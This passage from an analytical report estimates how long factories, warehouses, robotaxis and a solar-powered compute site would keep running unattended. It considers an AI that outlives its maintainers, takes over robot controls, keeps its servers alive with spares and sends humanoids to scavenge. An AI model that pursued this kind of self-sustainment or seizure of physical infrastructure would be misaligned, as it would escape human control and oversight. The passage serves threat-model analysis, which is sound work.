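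All the figures in the next table are estimates, and the ranges reflect the assumptions above. The shortest limit in each column sets the run time.

| Estimated limit | Car-body line | Robotic warehouse | Robotaxi fleet | Solar site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Hours to days | Hours to days | 5–7 hours | 3–4 years |
| Exceptions | 10–90 minutes | 1–22 hours | Under 2 hours; 17 hours to 4 days on clear roads | About a year for the robots, none for the server |
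| Inputs and outlets | 1–4 hours | 2–12 hours | Days to weeks, until sensors are dirty | None |
| Wear | 2–17 days | Months | Months | Years |
| Computing | Weeks or more | Weeks or more | Weeks or more, if phone networks stay up | 1–7 years, including cooling |
| **Run time** | **10–90 minutes** | **1–12 hours** | **Under 2 hours; 5–7 hours on clear roads** | **9–27 months** |
| **With assured power** | **Unchanged** | **Little changed** | **Under 2 hours; 17 hours to 4 days on clear roads** | **1–7 years** |

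The solar site would run thousands of times longer than the car-body line because it makes no physical products. An AI could therefore keep running long after it had lost the ability to manufacture anything, and buying its own solar panels would do little to keep a factory going.

### Stopped machines and ruined ones

Most of these machines would still be in good condition when they stopped. A welding line stopped by a crooked panel in one clamp would need a few minutes' work, and a robotaxi with an empty battery would need a charge. If people came back the next day and the power was on, they could restart much of the equipment within hours.

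Stopped robots would get harder to restart with time. After some months without power, lithium-ion batteries that were already nearly empty may be too damaged to charge safely. After about a year, FANUC's arms would start to lose their position records. Over several years, roofs would leak onto the electronics. A dry warehouse full of stopped robots could still supply useful parts a decade later.

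Stopping can badly damage some facilities. The molten contents of an aluminum smelter begin to solidify after about four or five hours without power, and crews may then need months to dig out and rebuild the cells. Glass furnaces have a similar problem. Underground mines flood when their pumps stop, and a chip factory would lose many of its unfinished wafers, though most of its machines might survive.

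For an AI that outlived its maintainers, these deadlines could matter more than the run times. If the car-body line stopped after an hour, the AI might still have a year to send a robot to restart it, but it would have only a few hours to get one to the smelter.

### What preparation and a capable AI could add

People planned and prepared for all the long unattended runs. They filled the magazines, tested the ship or pumped nitrogen into the tube. If people knew they were leaving, they could also prepare other systems by replacing worn parts, clearing the roads, charging every car and letting machines restart without a manual reset. A car-body line with large stocks of panels and space for finished bodies might then run for a weekend, as the best machining cells do, but only if its engineers had also eliminated most minor stoppages.

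A capable AI could keep the robots running longer if it took over their controls and could resolve, say, nine in ten of the problems that now need a person.

- On the car-body line, the time between stoppages would rise from about nine minutes to an hour and a half. The AI could retry a bad grip, skip a damaged body or give a broken arm's welds to its neighbor. The panels would still run out within one to four hours unless mobile robots could fetch more.
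- In the warehouse, the AI could route robots around fallen boxes and have them push some boxes aside. If it needed the goods only for itself, the full docks would no longer matter. Half the robots could still be working after about four weeks, provided the stuck ones did not block them.
- The robotaxis might run for one to five weeks on clear roads if they could charge themselves. Without charging, it could park the cars and save their few hours of driving for when it needed them.
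- At the solar site, the AI could move its work off failing chips. With one spare server, inverter, battery controller and cooling unit, and a robot able to fit them, the site's 15 months at IBM's average failure rate would become about five years.

The nine-in-ten figure is most plausible for the robotaxis, whose remote agents mainly give advice, and least plausible for the car-body line, where most stoppages start in the equipment around the robots. A welding arm on a fixed base cannot reach a panel that has fallen behind the next cell. An AI could see the panel on a camera and know what to do, but it would need a machine with hands in the building to retrieve it. Turyshev leaves people similar jobs in orbit, such as freeing a stuck robot, repairing a bent latch or finding a leak that the sensors cannot locate.

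Even with perfect control, an AI could not make a new inverter or restore the grid. It could make its stock last longer by salvaging parts, as Turyshev also recommends doing in orbit, and by running everything more slowly. It could also send the two humanoids at the solar site to scavenge in the nearest town, as in Byrnes's thought experiment, if they could get there and back on one charge.
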